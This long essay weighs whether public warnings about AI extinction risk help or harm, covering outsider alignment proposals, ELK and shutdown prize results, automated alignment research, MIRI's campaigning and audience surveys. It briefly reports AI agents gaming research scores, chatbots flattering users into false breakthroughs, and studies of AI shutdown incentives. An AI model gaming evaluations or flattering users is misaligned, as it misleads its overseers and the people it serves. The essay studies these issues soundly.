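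Stuart Russell, a computer scientist who testified for Musk's side, told the court that the winner-take-all struggle over AGI is a threat to humanity. OpenAI's founders had knowingly entered that struggle. Their caution could be worth the loss of several months of preparation if it makes a disaster much less likely, but if competition makes them less cautious, the warnings will have reduced the time to prepare without adding much safety.

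### Is doom talk an advertisement?

Critics outside the field often suspect that talk of extinction helps sell AI. In May 2023 the Center for AI Safety, a non-profit, published a one-sentence statement that placed the risk of extinction from AI alongside pandemics and nuclear war. Many of the people who signed it, including Altman, were developing AI themselves. Ryan Calo, a law professor, responded in Undark that "Doomsaying is great marketing".

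Calo argued that if people hear AI could end human existence, they will think it must be important, businesses will worry about being left behind, and politicians will want to invest so that China doesn't win. He also thought companies would find it cheaper to discuss a distant catastrophe than to deal with the bias, surveillance and job losses AI was already causing. He expected work on extinction to amount to some vague papers, workshops and donations to sympathetic laboratories.

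Calo pointed out that technology companies had laid off many of their privacy, security and ethics staff, and the stock market had rewarded them for it. He also cited Altman's warning that OpenAI would leave Europe if regulation there became too burdensome. This is evidence that companies dislike expensive obligations, but not that fear of extinction won them customers or investors, and Calo offered no figures on that. He believed most signatories were sincere. One reader replied that perhaps they wanted people to believe in the risk because they believed in it themselves.

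The 2015 emails support that reader's view, at least about OpenAI's founders. Altman and Musk were discussing the danger in private before they had a company or a product. That December they exchanged drafts of the opening paragraphs of OpenAI's announcement, which Musk said was meant to attract top talent. The drafts are about benefiting humanity and spreading AI widely, and they don't mention extinction. That omission would be odd if the founders thought talk of doom was good advertising.

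But Calo's argument about the effect of warnings doesn't require anyone to be lying, because a sincere warning can still work as an advertisement. Researchers could test the argument by checking whether investment in AI companies rose after prominent warnings, but nobody seems to have done so. They would struggle to separate the effect of the warnings from that of the new models, as with LessWrong's traffic in 2023.

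### What another warning adds now

Several commenters on the Toxoplasma post thought that the desire for profit already outweighed any influence doom talk once had. One wrote that people would now pursue AI for money, power and status. Another imagined an entrepreneur who hears that a machine could kill everybody and concludes that it must also be powerful enough to make people billionaires.

That was in April 2023, and the commercial motive has grown greatly since. KTVU put OpenAI's value at $852 billion at the time of the verdict. *Fortune* reported in October 2026 that Amazon, Alphabet, Microsoft and Meta planned combined capital spending of up to about $740 billion for the year. Not all of that is for AI, but at that rate the four companies would take about 27 minutes to spend the $38 million that Musk gave OpenAI. In 2017 Sutskever thought AGI would need less than $10 billion of hardware,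 an amount the four would now spend in about five days.

If a frightening book persuaded investors to put an extra $1 billion into AI, that would be about 0.14% of what the four companies planned to spend in 2026. If progress were proportional to spending, a year's progress would arrive about 12 hours sooner. In 2015, the same amount would have been more than seven times what OpenAI's non-profit had raised in donations by 2024.

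A warning could still have a larger effect if it reached someone able to start or fund an AI company. Fear of AI evidently doesn't always stop people from doing so, since Musk started another AI company, xAI, in 2023 after worrying about AI for many years. But a new competitor now needs far more money than OpenAI did, and investors who can supply that much have surely heard of AI already.

Governments are the main exception. A government that comes to see AGI as a weapon its rivals must not get first could fund a large programme or remove obstacles for its companies. Calo's worry about China applies here, and Brockman was already thinking about a government project in 2017. But governments can also restrict AI, as Yudkowsky and Soares ask them to do. A warning's effect on a government probably depends on whether officials conclude that they must build AGI first or that nobody should build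 it.

Warning more of the general public about AI doom would probably have almost no effect on the speed of AI development. Someone who first reads about AI doom in late 2026 has very likely used a chatbot already, and doesn't need Yudkowsky's warnings to learn that AI is powerful.

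## Could an outsider supply the decisive idea?

One idea that solved alignment would be worth more than all the time wasted on bad proposals, so premise 5 is false if newcomers have a reasonable chance of finding one. People who defend newcomers think experts may be searching in the wrong places without noticing, though few of them think most newcomers' proposals are good.

### Why experts might miss it

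When johnswentworth complained in 2022 that newcomers keep starting with the same few ideas, several people replied along these lines. The fullest reply came at least three years later from foodforthought, a commenter with a senior position in another discipline. Foodforthought argued that while nobody in a field knows what will turn out to be true, insiders share tools, analogies and background knowledge as well as hypotheses, so they put a vast effort into a tiny part of the space they could be searching. Outsiders don't share the experts' false beliefs, but they also lack the true ones, and foodforthought accepted that in a reasonably rigorous field most expert beliefs are true.

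Alignment may not be that rigorous yet. Wentworth himself called it "preparadigmatic", meaning roughly that its researchers haven't settled on basic theories and methods. That makes it more likely that some of what they believe is wrong.

A commenter called moridinamael worried that researchers give up on ideas merely because they might fail. If every idea might fail in some way, the field could end up with many ideas abandoned early and never developed. Wentworth answered partly with his point that a scheme has to survive surprises. He added that people often say nobody knows whether something will work when there is plenty of evidence from similar cases, which is just harder to explain than the result of a formal experiment.

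Quintin Pope trusted this kind of reasoning less. He thought it was very hard to reason correctly without experiments, and that the alignment community often dismissed useful ideas for the wrong reasons. For example, he thought rewarding an AI for making you smile was a terrible idea that would probably fail, but nobody had clearly explained to him what would make it fail. Wentworth replied that in such a young field nobody can prove that an idea will work or that it will fail, so most people should drop ideas that look unlikely to work. He said one or two people could continue with them, so that the whole field isn't relying on the same judgement.

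Radford Neal was more worried that the objections might be wrong. Suppose a newcomer suggests idea A, and a mentor explains why it won't work. The newcomer moves on to B, hears another objection, and eventually reaches something nobody has tried. But B may have been right and the mentor's objection wrong. Neal thought a newcomer would find it easier to question an objection in a paper than one from a mentor. Wentworth said he gave his trainees little feedback on their ideas because he didn't want them to get used to deferring to him.

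Mistaken objections could be common even if experts are usually right. If experts have rejected 50 ideas, and each rejection independently has a 95% chance of being correct, the chance that all 50 are correct is 0.95⁵⁰, or about 8%. On average, two or three would be wrong. Someone would have to recheck all 50 to find the mistakes, and refuting one objection to an idea doesn't show that the idea works.

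Foodforthought proposed inviting established people from other rigorous fields to small workshops, then pairing the promising ones with alignment experts. At worst, an unsuitable guest would take up a workshop place for a few days. Foodforthought admitted to being the sort of person who would benefit. The plan is a weak argument for unsolicited forum posts, because it relies on choosing outsiders carefully and giving them an expert to talk to.

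### What open calls have produced

Several organisations have asked strangers for alignment ideas and paid for the best ones. The AI Alignment Prize received 99 entries over four rounds between 2017 and 2019 and made 17 awards, but entries fell from 40 in the first round to 10 in the last.

In early 2022, the Alignment Research Center (ARC), a non-profit that Paul Christiano founded after leaving OpenAI, ran a larger contest on a problem that *Eliciting latent knowledge* (Christiano, Cotra and Xu, 2021) had described a few weeks earlier. In the paper's example, an AI predicts what a security camera will show and helps to choose plans that keep a diamond safe. A plan that lets a thief take the diamond and feeds the camera a false picture would look just as good as one that works. The AI's internal state may contain the fact that the diamond is gone, and the problem is how to extract it. According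 to ARC's *Prizes for ELK proposals*, the goal is to make AI models honestly answer straightforward questions when they know the answer.

One approach is to train a second program, the reporter, to answer questions about the scene. A good reporter translates what the predicting AI knows, while a bad one answers with what a person watching the video would believe. Both give the same answers whenever people can tell what happened, so ordinary training may produce either.

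Alignment Research Center's *ELK First Round Contest Winners* lists $70,000 in awards to eight people, from 30 proposals by 25 people. Sam Marks won the largest, $20,000, for the idea that an honest reporter's answers should change smoothly. Suppose a thief repeatedly puts a fake picture in front of the camera, taking half as long each time as the time before. Eventually the thief does it between two frames, so the video shows nothing odd. An honest reporter gives almost the same answers about that attempt as about the previous one. A reporter that imitates a human viewer switches from "stolen" to "safe", so training could penalise such jumps.

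ARC found a case in which this fails. The predicting AI might store its knowledge as something like sentences, where adding the word "not" barely alters the text but greatly changes its meaning. An honest reporter's answers would then change sharply too.

The Alignment Research Center (ARC) received 197 proposals in all. It awarded 32 prizes of $5,000 to $20,000 and 24 honourable mentions of $1,000, totalling $274,000, according to its *ELK prize results*. To win a prize, a proposal only had to overcome every counterexample ARC had already published, and ARC responded to the winning approaches with new counterexamples. The number and quality of the entries surprised ARC, and some of the tricks were new to it. But most entries explored approaches it had already considered, and they resembled one another more than it had expected.

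Many of the successful entrants weren't outsiders. Abram Demski worked at MIRI and Victoria Krakovna worked at DeepMind. ARC would have given Holden Karnofsky $15,000 for his first-round proposals, but he was ineligible because he sat on its board. There seems to be no record of a winning proposal becoming a method that AI developers use. The contest may have helped more by attracting people. Marks was then a doctoral student in mathematics and later joined Anthropic to work on alignment, though he might have done so without the contest.

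The AI Alignment Awards, whose results were announced in 2023, received 118 submissions on two problems and gave seven main prizes worth $61,000 in total. Even some winners had no solution to offer. Thane Ruthenis's proposal won $11,000. Wentworth, one of the judges, praised Ruthenis's grasp of part of the problem but thought the proposal itself wasn't particularly promising, and Ruthenis agreed.

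Maximilian Snyder also won $11,000, for proving that two sensible-sounding rules about shutting down an AI contradict each other. One rule says that if two actions make shutdown equally likely, the AI should prefer the one with the higher expected score. The other says it should prefer an action that scores better whether or not shutdown happens. These invented numbers show the conflict.

| Action | Chance of shutdown | Score if shut down | Score if not | Expected score |
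|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 90% | 10 | 0 | 9.0 |
| B | 90% | 5 | 6 | 5.1 |
| C | 10% | 4 | 5 | 4.9 |
| D | 10% | 11 | 1 | 2.0 |

A and B make shutdown equally likely, so the AI prefers A, which has the higher expected score. It prefers C to D for the same reason. But whether or not shutdown happens, B scores higher than C, and D scores higher than A. The AI therefore prefers A to B, B to C, C to D and D to A, so it has no best choice.

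The philosopher Elliott Thornley won the largest prize, $16,000. He proved that, under certain conditions, a more useful AI will try to prevent or cause its own shutdown in more situations. He then proposed dropping one of the conditions by building an AI with no preference between being shut down sooner and later, even if someone makes one option slightly better. To train it, engineers would put it in the same situation repeatedly and reward it for varying its choice.

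Thornley and colleagues later tested this training method on simple AI agents in small simulated worlds, so his entry is the clearest case of a prize-winning idea that led to further work. No company is known to have trained a leading model this way. Another winning team, which included Ethan Perez of Anthropic, used language models to write 154 sets of test questions and found that larger models were more likely to repeat a user's preferred answer. Researchers now test for this fault routinely, but the work came from inside the field and would almost certainly have appeared without a prize.

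The UK government's AI Security Institute opened a much bigger call for applications in July 2025, welcoming even people who were "just beginning to explore" the subject. It received more than 800 applications from 466 institutions in 42 countries, according to its *Funding 60 projects to advance AI alignment research*. It shortlisted 101 and funded 60, or about one in thirteen of all applications. The fund came to £27 million, about £450,000 per project.

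Some of the grants went to distinguished outsiders. The economists Dirk Bergemann and Stephen Morris are using the theory of incentives and information to study how to control AI, including what an AI system should remember or forget. Eva Silverstein and Surya Ganguli at Stanford are testing a training method whose results follow a known probability distribution, so that engineers can better predict what kind of model they will get.

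Apart from being new to alignment, these people have little in common with someone who posts a first idea on LessWrong. The institute's staff also helped shortlisted applicants with their plans, much as foodforthought recommends. It's too early to say whether any of the projects will change the field. The UK government expected a second round when it announced the grants in February 2026, but the AI Security Institute's *The Alignment Project* later described a similar programme in 2026 as unlikely.

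### Would anyone recognise it?

Anyone can check Snyder's circle with a pencil, but that kind of check can't show whether Thornley's training method would still work on an AI far more capable than people.

In *Automated alignment is harder than you think*, Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues (2026) call a task "crisp" if it has clear standards of success, as proving a theorem does, and "fuzzy" if it doesn't. They argue that alignment research involves more fuzzy tasks than capabilities research does, because nobody can safely test whether a powerful system would cause a disaster by giving it the chance. Researchers have to use indirect evidence, such as honesty tests and experiments on weaker models, and judge what it implies.

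Mathematics doesn't have this difficulty. AI systems solved several famous open problems in 2026, and a program such as Lean can check every step of a formal proof. People would need to take very little on trust from an unknown amateur with such a proof, but someone would still have to confirm that the formal statement matches the original problem.

Experts can also share a mistake for a long time. Bowkis and colleagues cite the aether, an invisible medium that most nineteenth-century physicists thought carried light. They gave it up only after an experiment in 1887 and Einstein's theory of special relativity in 1905. Einstein was working in a patent office at the time, which helps the case for outsiders, although he had trained as a physicist and other physicists could test his predictions without risking a catastrophe.

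The philosopher Joe Carlsmith, in a 2025 essay on automating alignment research, is more optimistic about some of the field because he thinks much of the research is like normal empirical science, which people are fairly good at judging. He thinks formal methods can help with some of the rest. He worries more about conceptual research, because people evaluate it mainly by thinking about it, and he notes that they already disagree about which existing alignment research is good. This is a problem for newcomers, because a person without a laboratory is more likely to produce a conceptual proposal than an experiment.

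It is even harder to recognise a good idea if good ideas are rare. Take a purely illustrative case in which one proposal in 10,000 is sound, and reviewers accept 90% of the sound ones and only 1% of the rest. The share of accepted proposals that are sound is

(0.0001 × 0.9) ÷ (0.0001 × 0.9 + 0.9999 × 0.01) ≈ 0.9%.

These reviewers would rarely miss a good idea, but more than 99% of the proposals they accepted would be unsound. For half of the accepted proposals to be sound, the reviewers would have to accept only about one in every 11,000 unsound proposals.

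More reviewers would help if they made independent mistakes. With the same error rates, a second panel would raise the share of approved proposals that are sound to about 45%, and a third would raise it to about 99%. But if an unsound proposal gets past the first panel because of a blind spot all the experts share, it will get past the other panels too. The experts' shared assumptions are the best reason to want outsiders, but they are also a reason to distrust the experts' approval of an outsider's idea.

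Bowkis and colleagues raise a similar problem about combining safety evidence. If five independent tests each have a 10% chance of being misleading, the chance that all five are misleading is one in 100,000, but it could be nearly one in ten if they all rely on the same doubtful assumption.

This affects premise 5, because a good idea helps only if somebody recognises and uses it. The reviewers in the example accept about 111 unsound proposals for every sound one. Accepting unsound proposals did little harm in ARC's contest, where the winner of a flawed entry received some money and a counterexample to the proposal, but it could be disastrous if a company relied on one. Wentworth has suggested a stricter standard than failing to find a flaw. It requires a positive argument that the scheme works, and another that people could probably recover if it didn't.

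### Breakthroughs that aren't

Chatbots have made it much easier for people to believe they have solved a scientific problem. In September 2025, eggsyntax warned in *Your LLM-assisted scientific breakthrough probably isn't real* that many more people have been fooled than have made real breakthroughs. Typically, someone with no published research in the subject has a long conversation with a chatbot, which tells them their idea is important. It may also tell them that their doubts are evidence for the idea. AI is one of the most common subjects, along with physics, mathematics and consciousness.

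The post recommends showing the idea to a different leading model from a fresh account, without revealing whose idea it is, since chatbots tend to flatter the author. The person should decide beforehand how much weight to give the answer. They should then work out a specific prediction, publish it, and only afterward run an experiment that could prove it wrong.

The commenter Charlie Steiner objected that plenty of real science doesn't follow this recipe. He would ask whether the person knows the state of the art and has done the hard work of making the idea useful to other scientists. eggsyntax largely agreed, but feared that people who had been fooled would assume any exception applied to them.

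A modest claim about a small model can go through the whole procedure. But a scheme for controlling a superintelligence may not predict anything that people can test today, which would leave its author with only another chatbot's opinion of whether it works.

The post also warns against the opposite mistake of dismissing an idea because an AI helped with it. AI already helps with a lot of science, and some outsiders will use it well. But it will probably increase the number of bad proposals faster than the number of good ones, which will make reviewing harder. If the earlier example had ten times as many unsound proposals and twice as many sound ones, less than 0.2% of the proposals the reviewers accepted would be sound.

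### AI as the alignment researcher

AI systems are also starting to do alignment research themselves, which was the commonest newcomer's idea in 2022. Anthropic's *Automated Alignment Researchers* (2026) reports on nine copies of Claude Opus 4.6 that looked for ways to train a strong model using a weaker one as its teacher. The weak teacher stands in for people who have to supervise AI cleverer than they are. If *w* is the weak teacher's performance, *s* the strong model's performance after these lessons and *m* the best it could achieve with correct answers to learn from, the score is

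(*s* − *w*) ÷ (*m* − *w*).

Two human researchers spent seven days improving four existing methods and scored 0.23. After another five days, at a cost of about $18,000, the copies of Claude had reached 0.97. Their best method also scored 0.94 on mathematics and 0.47 on programming, but it made no statistically significant difference when Anthropic tried it on one of its production models. Some copies cheated, and Anthropic disqualified those entries. One copy found that the most common answer to a mathematics problem was usually right, so it told the strong model to choose that answer instead of using the teacher.

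Chen, Wen and Kirchner (2026), in *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures*, came closer to comparing AI ideas with human ones. Teams of five agents running Claude Opus 4.8 spent up to 48 hours trying to correct one fault in a small model, such as deception or giving in to a user's false beliefs. In each attempt, the agents could train the model for about 30 minutes. A separate program then ran three to five tests of that fault and measured how much of the gap between the original model's score and a perfect one the attempt had closed.

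The overall score was the geometric mean of these fractions, which favors methods that improve on every test. With two tests, for example, a method that closed 50% of the gap on one and 8% on the other would score √(0.5 × 0.08), or 20%. A method that made no progress on one of the tests would score zero. Chen and colleagues also rejected any method that significantly damaged the model's general abilities, and kept one test hidden from the agents. Anthropic reports that the agents closed between 26% and 96% of the gap across ten kinds of fault.

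For comparison, 28 researchers with an average of two and a half years in AI safety contributed 30 ideas covering seven of the faults. Each could spend up to eight hours on an idea. The agents' best method beat the best human idea on all seven faults, after an average of 6.4 hours. On three of them, no human idea improved the score without significantly damaging the model's abilities.

The comparison favored the agents, as Chen and colleagues acknowledge. The researchers couldn't revise their ideas after seeing results, and the agents' figure was the best of about 150 attempts, some of which were bound to be lucky. But people who post proposals on a forum are in much the same position as those researchers, because they have no chance to improve their ideas by experiment, and most have less experience.

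Chen and colleagues then gave each of the 30 human ideas to a fresh team of agents as a starting point. These teams did about as well as teams that chose their own. This suggests that when there is a reliable score to aim for, one more suggestion adds little. It doesn't show that human ideas are worthless, since all the agents had read research literature written by people.

The evidence on variety is less clear. In Anthropic's earlier study, agents without different starting points soon settled on similar ideas and made much less progress, so outsiders might help by suggesting unusual directions. But the starting points that helped were only vague hints, which an AI could presumably write. In the later study, giving the five agents on a team different human ideas did not improve results, even though agents left to themselves also settled on similar ideas (on sycophancy, 98% of their methods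 were of the same basic type).

The human ideas weren't especially original either. For two of the faults, an AI judge rated their novelty at 36 and 41 out of 100, compared with 39 and 42 for the agents' winning methods. When Chen and colleagues told agents to submit only novel methods, the winners' ratings rose to 64 and 66. In a separate audit, one of those methods did much better than the usual approach and the other did worse.

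### More valuable, or less necessary?

AI is making outsiders' ideas less necessary for fixing faults that researchers can already measure. An agent costs about $4 an hour to run, excluding the chips it uses for training, while Chen and colleagues paid their human researchers $150 an hour. At those rates, agents could also test 1,000 proposals from the public for eight hours each for about $32,000, compared with $1.2 million for people. An outsider with a testable idea could get a fairer hearing than in 2022, but an agent may well have produced the same idea already.

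The results don't extend to problems without a reliable score. Bowkis and colleagues expect AI mistakes on such problems to be harder to spot than human ones, partly because training an AI to win people's approval leaves the errors that people tend to miss. Even with a clear score, Chen and colleagues found cheating in 39 of 1,601 attempts. In most of these, the agent resubmitted an unchanged method to try to get a better result by chance.

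Anthropic suggests that the main bottleneck in alignment research could become evaluating ideas instead of generating them. If so, the decisive contribution might be a way to tell whether a powerful system is safe. An outsider could conceivably supply that, and the most likely candidate is probably an expert in a neighbouring field who works closely with alignment researchers. A general warning to the public is an indirect way to find such a person.

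Newcomers without that background could still help in a smaller way. Chen and colleagues point out that agents can't work on a fault that nobody has noticed or built a test for, and they would like a tool that turns a few examples of a new fault into a proper test. Someone who uses a chatbot every day might find those examples without knowing any alignment theory. Others could reproduce them in minutes, which is far easier than judging a plan to control a superintelligence.

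## How have researchers weighed speaking openly against keeping quiet?

Premise 5 compares the harm from weak proposals with everything else a warning achieves. Few people have made exactly that comparison. Most have asked more broadly whether public warnings speed up work on making AI safe more than work on making it powerful.

In 2022, a LessWrong commenter replied to someone who thought people deserved to know the probable future. The commenter had expected warnings to advance AI safety more than AI capabilities, but in retrospect doubted it, and was moderately pessimistic about new warnings unless the audience was carefully chosen. The alignment researcher Vanessa Kosoy had put the chance of success at 30%. If a warning leads somebody to build unsafe AI sooner, she has less time and her chance of success presumably falls. The warning might also bring in talented people, but the commenter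 didn't think past efforts had obviously been worth it.

The commenter also pointed out that nobody had hidden the arguments. Bostrom had written a book and Yudkowsky had gone on a popular podcast. Louder campaigns carried risks. Most of the alignment researchers the commenter talked to thought Slaughterbots, a campaign against autonomous weapons, had been a bad idea. It hadn't clearly delayed anything, and it had probably alienated the military, which would matter if a military project got close to AGI first.

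In 2023 a writer on the EA Forum worried that warnings about AI had succeeded too soon. Leading scientists and executives had just signed the statement on extinction risk from AI, and politicians were staking their reputations on the issue. But the writer thought AI capable of threatening humanity was probably more than ten years away, so the alarm might look silly by 2028, just as the real danger was beginning and campaigners most needed support. The writer advised people to admit that they didn't know when the danger would arrive, and not to antagonise those who worked on AI's present harms.

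Several readers replied that AI would keep doing such impressive things that nobody would call the alarm silly, and the writer accepted this as a strong counterargument. But another reader expected people to benefit from AI, see no catastrophe, and conclude that the "doomers" had tried to hold back something wonderful.

AI has since improved too fast to be dismissed as a fad, but a backlash came anyway. In *The Adolescence of Technology*, Amodei (2026) blamed it on sensational voices who used language reminiscent of religion or science fiction and called for extreme actions without the evidence to justify them. He thought this had polarised the issue, and that by 2025 and 2026 AI's opportunities were driving many political decisions. However, Amodei runs a company that some of those voices want to stop, and governments can favour AI for economic reasons whether or not they have heard bad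 arguments against it.

The Centre for Media, Technology and Democracy's *Why Did We Stop Talking About The AI Apocalypse?* (2026) gives a more ordinary explanation. People started using AI for work, school and planning their children's birthday parties, and moved on. By this account, the change had more to do with habit than with embarrassment about a false alarm.

### Can a warning be too gloomy?

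Yudkowsky wrote "Death With Dignity" partly to keep people motivated when the odds looked terrible. In *Don't die with dignity; instead play to your outs*, landfish (2022) wrote that it had demotivated them, because the phrase usually refers to terminally ill patients who choose to end their lives. landfish preferred an idea from the card game Magic: The Gathering. A player who is losing badly works out which cards could still win the game, and plays to be ready if they draw one. For AI, these "outs" might be a new alignment strategy, an exceptional researcher or a policy that buys time.

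landfish had recently talked to a leading alignment researcher who had lost some motivation because Yudkowsky kept saying that every plan would fail. This is one anecdote, and landfish was unsure how common the problem was. But if a warning brings in a thousand beginners and discourages a few experienced people, it could reduce the amount of good work even if the beginners do no harm at all.

Some commenters thought the hopeful version was dangerous too. Unlike card players, who know what is in the deck, nobody knows all the ways humanity might survive AI, and someone who believes they have found the only one may feel justified in doing something reckless. One commenter argued that it is much easier to think of a plan that does huge damage than one that solves the problem, so a few rash people could outweigh many sensible ones. landfish replied that people drawn to destructive plans tend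 to be bad at carrying them out.

*Reflections on My Own Missing Mood*, another LessWrong post from 2022, is about how gloom affects the public. It argues that people have many crises to worry about, so they ignore both the unlikely and the inevitable ones. Campaigners therefore need to give the impression that the chance of doom is above 5% if nobody acts and below 95% if people do. The writer wanted pessimists to tell the truth without exaggerating. In the writer's opinion, pessimists had dismissed some twenty suggestions, from regulation to a giant red stop button, to convince optimists that the danger was real, and kept dismissing them after the optimists had agreed.

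One reader answered that the pessimists had examined these ideas hoping to find a good one. Another thought the right attitude depended on how hard alignment is. Trying lots of things might work if it is five times as hard as people hope, but if it is 100,000 times as hard, researchers have to drop weak ideas quickly and concentrate on the few that might succeed. On that view, a gloomy warning could improve the average proposal by discouraging people with easy answers, though the reader admitted that a few researchers might give up.

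### MIRI turns to the public

MIRI used to talk mainly to people who might help solve the technical problem. In its end-of-year update, MIRI (2024) wrote that it had begun turning to communications and governance in 2023.

MIRI (2024) explained at the start of the year why it was speaking openly. It had lost hope that anyone would find a technical solution in time, and the public had taken the warnings better than it expected. Yudkowsky's article was *TIME*'s most visited page for a week. At a US Senate forum in 2023, Chuck Schumer, the majority leader, opened by asking guests for their probability of doom. MIRI still thought policy was very unlikely to save humanity, but it knew of no plan with a better chance.

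Lisa Thiergart of MIRI dissented in a footnote. She wanted MIRI to develop technical arguments for regulators, government science advisers and decision makers at AI companies, instead of philosophical arguments for the public. She expected persuading the companies to achieve more than regulation over the next one to three years.

Readers raised other objections. One feared that MIRI would lose all credibility if alignment seemed to make progress in the next few years, even if the progress wasn't real. Someone else replied that this was why MIRI should say what it believes, since people ought to trust it less if it turns out to be wrong. Another reader estimated that only 10 to 20 people had ever tried an original approach to alignment, too few to show that the problem was hopeless. This reader wanted more people with different assumptions to try, and worried that MIRI's pessimism would deter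 them.

In May MIRI (2024) published its communications strategy, whose only objective was to persuade the major powers to shut down frontier AI development. Its main audience was policymakers, followed by their advisers and the general public. Several people had told MIRI's communications manager to be more diplomatic. The manager declined, arguing that plenty of organisations were already offering compromises, and that politicians would pass strong enough laws only if they understood that everyone, including their own children, would otherwise die.

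The strategy asked readers to talk to their friends and family, vote with AI risk in mind and apply for jobs. MIRI did not want to organise protests then, but it now asks visitors to its website to contact their representatives and pledge to march in Washington. ControlAI's *How You Can Help* offers tools for contacting lawmakers in one to three minutes. PauseAI's *Take action* suggests learning about alignment, but mostly asks people to email politicians, protest, hand out flyers and donate. None of these campaigns asks the public for alignment ideas.

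MIRI even accepts part of premise 4. Its older *Take Action* page lists alignment among the careers worth considering, but warns that such research often overlaps with capabilities work and can easily do more harm than good. MIRI evidently sees this as a reason to choose carefully what it asks of people, not as a reason to keep quiet.

This weakens the argument about newcomers a good deal. thezvi had already made an exception for publicity that recruits people to stop or slow AI. Someone who finishes a frightening book and wants to help can now send an email in three minutes, whereas Wentworth thought it took newcomers about five years to become useful at alignment. But we don't know how many senders would otherwise have written a proposal, and some will do both.

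The campaigns also have to persuade people to do what they ask. According to *March to Stop Superintelligence*, a page on the website of Yudkowsky and Soares's book, the march will take place only if 100,000 people pledge to come, because a small march can send the wrong message. At one point the counter stood at 1,056, about 1% of the target. A commenter on *Conditional Kickstarter for the "Don't Build It" March* pledged despite disagreeing with the book, but suspected that more people would sign up if the page appealed to everyone who opposes building superintelligence, including those who aren't convinced that it would kill us all.

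### Soares's case for courage

In *A case for courage, when speaking of AI danger*, Soares (2025) argued that people who believe AI could kill everyone should say so plainly and often, especially if they work in policy. He thought listeners notice when a speaker is ashamed of a belief and then treat it as shameful. He described a dinner with an elected official at which the boldest guest suggested that AI might help Iranians work out how to make nuclear material. The official was more worried about a superintelligence wiping humanity out, perhaps starting within three years.

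Soares's main evidence was the response to advance copies of his book. He and Yudkowsky asked roughly seven national security professionals for an endorsement. Five praised it strongly, one gave a qualified statement and one had no time. Soares also acknowledged that most people who worked in AI declined to comment, few of the celebrities who got unsolicited emails replied, and the members of Congress who praised the book in private would not do so in public.

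Endorsements are a reasonable test of whether respectable people will publicly support a blunt message, which many of his colleagues had doubted. They are a much weaker test of whether those people will do anything else. The private praise from Congress suggests that politicians can agree with a warning and still think it too risky to act on.

Soares and a friend also disagreed about SB 1047, a California AI safety bill that the governor vetoed in 2024. The friend, who had helped to draft it, thought a slightly weaker bill might have passed. Soares thought its supporters should have talked openly about extinction. He argued that politicians who believed everyone might die would have found it strange that the bill mainly required annual safety reports. He noted that JD Vance had described AI regulation as a way to protect established companies from competition. Soares acknowledged that he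 and his friend could each interpret the bill's failure as support for the view they already held.

Most objections in the comments were about manner. One reader agreed that people should speak without shame, but thought they could do so while making a milder claim, such as that the risk is real and society should do more about it. Another found it annoying when people treat a contentious belief as obvious, because listeners then feel less free to say they disagree. Soares replied that he didn't want anyone to pretend, but wanted people who think the danger is large to stop falling back on the argument that even a tiny risk deserves attention, which many listeners have learned to distrust.

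### What do warnings do to an audience?

Experiments give some support to speaking openly. Hoes and Gilardi showed people warnings about extinction to test the complaint that such warnings distract from the harm AI does now. *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026) reports that participants became more concerned about catastrophe but no less concerned about present harms. Funders and governments could still be distracted, because they have to divide limited money and staff between the two.

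*Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (Kestin and Soares, 2026) reports a survey of the audience at a talk Soares gave at Harvard in March 2026. Soares spoke for about 13 minutes, Greg Kestin put counterarguments to him for about 35, and then the audience asked questions. Of the roughly 180 people there, 89 answered the same survey before and after. They estimated how likely AI was to cause extinction or something similarly bad if companies carried on largely unimpeded, and their average estimate rose from 50.5% to 56.9%.

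| How much they had heard before | People | Raised their estimate | Lowered it | Average change (percentage points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A little | 15 | 60% | 0% | +12 |
| A moderate amount | 31 | 39% | 10% | +10 |
| A great deal | 32 | 22% | 3% | +3 |
| Expert level | 10 | 0% | 20% | −4 |

The remaining person had heard nothing. Only 16 of the 89 people at this public lecture were therefore new or nearly new to the subject, so such a talk may reach fewer potential newcomers than the size of its audience suggests. Those who had heard only a little also gained the most confidence in their estimates, by 0.8 on a five-point scale. A jump that big after an hour could produce the overconfident beginners that premise 3 describes.

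The survey has several weaknesses. The audience had chosen to attend, there was no comparison group, and people may have felt they ought to agree with a speaker they had just heard. The speaker, Soares, was also one of the two researchers. The researchers asked only about beliefs, so we don't know whether anyone later wrote to a politician or drafted an alignment scheme.

A larger test was less encouraging for doom talk. In *From Catastrophic to Concrete*, Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues (2025) asked 1,063 Americans which messages about AI would make them most likely to sign a petition or contact a representative. They tested 18 messages, three on each of six themes. In each of 15 questions, people saw four messages and chose the most and least compelling. Messages about jobs did best, followed by those about children. Existential risk came last overall and fourth among people aged 18 to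 24.

Because this method forces people to choose, it ranks messages well, but a message that comes last can still move some people to act. People also report only what they think would move them. Trippenbach and colleagues suggest that people avoid reminders of death and find an AI takeover too remote from their own experience. They point out that people seldom searched the internet for "AI regulation" until August 2025, when the press reported on suicides linked to chatbots.

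These results don't necessarily contradict Soares. An argument about extinction may persuade a national security official even if it doesn't persuade most voters, and MIRI mainly wants to reach officials. But campaigners who need many supporters might do better to talk about jobs and children. That would also attract fewer amateur alignment proposals, since someone afraid of losing a job has no particular reason to try to design a safe superintelligence.

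A separate worry is that doom talk could affect AI systems directly, even if no newcomer ever read it. Language models learn from text, including text in which AI deceives people and takes over, so they might pick up that behaviour. Developers may be able to reduce this risk by changing the training data.

### When one person can decide for everyone

Someone who decides to keep quiet can't stop other people from speaking. Bostrom, Douglas and Sandberg (2016), in *The Unilateralist's Curse and the Case for a Principle of Conformity*, showed that this makes harmful disclosures more likely than we might expect, even if everyone means well. Suppose 20 people know a dangerous secret, and each has an independent 5% chance of wrongly judging that it is safe to publish. The chance that at least one of them publishes it is

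1 − 0.95²⁰ ≈ 64%.

The most optimistic of the 20 effectively decides for all of them. In the fuller version of the model, each person estimates the value of publishing with a random error that follows a bell curve. If the true value is one standard deviation below zero, a single person has about a 16% chance of mistaking publishing for a good idea. With four people, the chance that at least one does is about 50%.

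In 1939 the Polish physicist Joseph Rotblat realised that uranium might make a bomb possible, and he had to decide whether to tell anyone. At first he vowed to keep quiet. After war broke out he confided in colleagues because he feared a German bomb, and this set off the British bomb project. He later decided that he had overestimated the German threat.

Bostrom and colleagues recommend that people in this position talk to the others who could act, take a vote, or defer to an existing institution. If they can't communicate, each should ask how good the idea would look if everyone else had decided against it. Under one set of assumptions, each person in a group of two should act only if the benefit seems at least 0.54 standard deviations above zero, and in a group of four the threshold rises to one standard deviation. *Rational Unilateralists Aren't So Cursed* discusses a similar solution,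 in which people learn from others' inaction.

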